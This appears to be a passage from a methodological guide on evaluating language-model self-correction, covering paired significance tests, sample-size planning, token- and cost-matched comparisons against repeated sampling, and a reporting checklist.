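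But feedback has fewer tasks left, and fewer of them are easy. It fixes 66 of its 260 remaining tasks (25.4%), while blind resampling fixes 66 of its 300 (22.0%). A blind retry on feedback's 260 tasks would fix only about 50 (19.2%). Feedback's advantage on the same tasks is therefore 6.2 points, although the raw rates differ by only 3.4. To measure this advantage, researchers can draw several blind answers for every failed task in advance, then look up the results for the tasks that remain unsolved with feedback.

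### How many tasks does it take to detect 4 points?

Feedback beat blind resampling by 40 tasks out of 1,000. Since both conditions used the same tasks, a paired test such as McNemar's is the natural way to check whether chance could explain the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats language model evaluations as experiments that need the usual statistical care.

Suppose feedback solved 105 tasks that blind resampling missed, and blind resampling solved 65 that feedback missed. If the two methods were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. Ignoring the pairing of results by task would widen it to 0.1 to 7.9 points.

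For planning, let d be the share of tasks on which two conditions disagree and δ the difference in accuracy to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

N = 7.85 × d/δ²

tasks. In the example, d is 0.17 and δ is 0.04, so about 830 tasks are enough. If the two conditions mostly solved the same tasks, and d were only 0.08, about 390 would do. With separate sets of tasks for the two conditions, each set would need nearly 2,000.

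The unaided result is a 1-point gain, from 100 fixes and 90 breaks, but its interval runs from a 1.7-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. Detecting a true gain of 1 point would take far more data, about 15,000 tasks.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a real comparison of about this size. Retrying with a diagnosis of the error fixed 18.5% of 1,068 failures, while retrying without one fixed 15.1%. Chance would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time, so the diagnosis probably helped, but most of the successful retries would have happened without it.

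Many tests are too small to detect such differences. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated that two models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval's 164 problems for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by about 8 points with it. If the researcher also averages over repeated runs, 2 to 4 points can be enough, because models often vary more between runs on the same question than they differ from each other across questions. These thresholds apply to the observed difference. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference, it must be about 40% larger than the threshold.

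Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual confidence intervals, which assume a normal distribution, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. Exact tests avoid that assumption. Repeated runs of one task also don't count as separate tasks, so Sheng and colleagues kept each task's runs together when they used a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data many times and recalculates the result each time.

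The model's success rate on the hammering task varied by 14.5 points over eleven rounds with identical code. Running all conditions at the same time is therefore safer than comparing a new method with a baseline measured earlier.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Sheng and colleagues set a margin of 5 points in advance and called two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay within it. The number of tasks should also be fixed in advance, unless the test allows for repeated looks at the data.

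### Matching methods by cost

The one-retry example gives every condition the same number of answers, but correction methods often involve several model calls per question and long critiques. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how to compare such methods fairly without correctness feedback.

Mirzaei tested seven methods:

- a single step-by-step answer
- a single answer that begins with a plan
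- Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and rewriting
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion, which always retries three times
- best-of-eight, in which the model picks one of eight answers
- a debate between three copies of the model

The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The two smaller models ran all seven methods and the largest ran four, which gives 36 comparisons across the two datasets.

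The baseline was self-consistency. Mirzaei generated a pool of 16 answers for each question, then repeatedly drew between 1 and 16 of them and took the vote. This gave a curve of accuracy against the number of tokens written. Mirzaei compared each method with the point on the curve that used the same average number of tokens, drawing a straight line between neighbouring points where necessary.

Self-Refine with the largest model generated 2,627 tokens per MATH-500 question and scored 66.7%, while one sampled answer scored 67.9%. The same number of tokens is enough for almost five independent answers, and a vote among that many would score 73.0%. Self-Refine is therefore 1.2 points behind a single answer but 6.3 points behind a vote that uses as many tokens.

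No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own answers. The table shows the difference between these methods and repeated sampling in percentage points, with an asterisk for each reliable loss.

| Model and question set | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|---|
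| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | -6.3 | -5.0 | -7.7* |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | -6.3 | -9.0* | -8.1* |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | -4.7* | -5.3* | -4.9 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | -5.1 | -4.2 | -14.1* |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | -3.6* | -5.5* | -2.6 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | -6.3* | -10.1* | -2.4 |

With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Mirzaei used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The ten losses remain significant when the correction is applied separately to each combination of model and question set. Only two remain significant when it covers all 36 comparisons: the 14.1-point loss for best-of-eight and the 10.1-point loss for forced Reflexion. The evidence for any single loss is therefore weaker than the asterisks indicate,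 but all 18 differences in the table are in the same direction.

For best-of-eight, Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing from the same eight answers, either letting the model pick one or taking the most common. Taking the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models, but only 1 to 2 points higher with the largest, a difference that chance could explain. The largest model rarely picked anything other than the most common answer, and when it did, its pick was usually wrong.

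A study should report how often a method's loop runs, because a comparison of final scores alone can treat very different procedures as the same method. With Reflexion, the smallest model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions and never retried, although about a quarter of its GSM8K answers and more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Its score was slightly above the baseline, but it came from one answer per question and doesn't measure the effect of reflection. The middle-sized model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions.

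With 150 questions, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 or 6 points, so smaller benefits remain possible. A limit of 1,024 tokens per response cut off some long solutions, which lowers the accuracy of a single answer more than that of a vote. On the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method produced an answer with the largest model, best-of-eight was 2.7 points ahead of the baseline, whereas it was 2.4 points behind on the full set. Those 109 questions were probably easier than the rest, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

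The models are also small and old by current standards. In SCoRe, revision beat voting at an equal number of responses, which suggests that training can reverse the ranking.

The same pool of answers can also provide the baseline for a method that uses the answer key if the researcher, instead of taking a vote, counts a question as solved when any of the drawn answers is right.

### When the comparison depends on the set-up

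Researchers don't agree on how to define an equal budget. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) defines it as the same number of generated outputs, while Mirzaei counts the tokens the model writes. Neither includes the text the model reads, which can be long when a prompt contains several earlier attempts. When Mirzaei also counted this text, the smallest model's loss with best-of-eight on GSM8K grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points.

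Some users also care about waiting time, which is shorter with sampling because independent answers can be generated in parallel, while revisions have to be generated one after another.

Comparing methods by attempts or by money can change which one wins. Suppose a fresh attempt at a long programming task costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a small repair costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time. Per attempt, starting afresh is three times as likely to succeed. But $10 pays for five repairs, and if their chances are independent, at least one will succeed 41% of the time. It is best to report attempts, tokens and money separately, so that readers can use the budget that matters to them.

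Changing the temperature can shift scores as much as changing the method. In Mirzaei, greedy answers scored between 1.5 points lower and 5.7 points higher than single answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Blind retries need some randomness, since Verma found that greedy retries repeat the same program. If the first answers are greedy and the retries are sampled, a fresh run may fix more or fewer answers than it breaks, so researchers have to measure both rates instead of assuming that they cancel out.

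Fresh attempts can be a weak baseline on long interactive tasks, where a failed attempt may reveal facts that a new one has to rediscover. On 100 WebShop shopping requests with GPT-5.4 nano, VEX², the method that plans an agent's remaining trials, solved every request that memory-free retry solved and 17 more. Blind resampling is still the right comparison because it shows how much the memory adds.

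Sometimes a fresh attempt isn't possible. A simulated robot can start again from the same position, but a real one may already have knocked the block off the table.

### A reporting checklist

A paper on self-correction should state:

- who or what judges the answers during the test, and whether a real user would have the same information
- what ends the attempts, and which answer counts
- the first score, and the numbers of fixes and breaks with their denominators
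- the net change when the model revises every answer without the key
- the score from blind resampling with the same first answers, stopping rule and limit on attempts
- the success rate at each attempt and the number of tasks still unsolved
- how often the model gives up right answers after a false alarm
- how often the correction loop runs, and how many answers the scoring software can't read before and after revision
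- the temperature, calls, tokens and money used by each condition
- paired intervals, the number of comparisons and the smallest difference the test could detect
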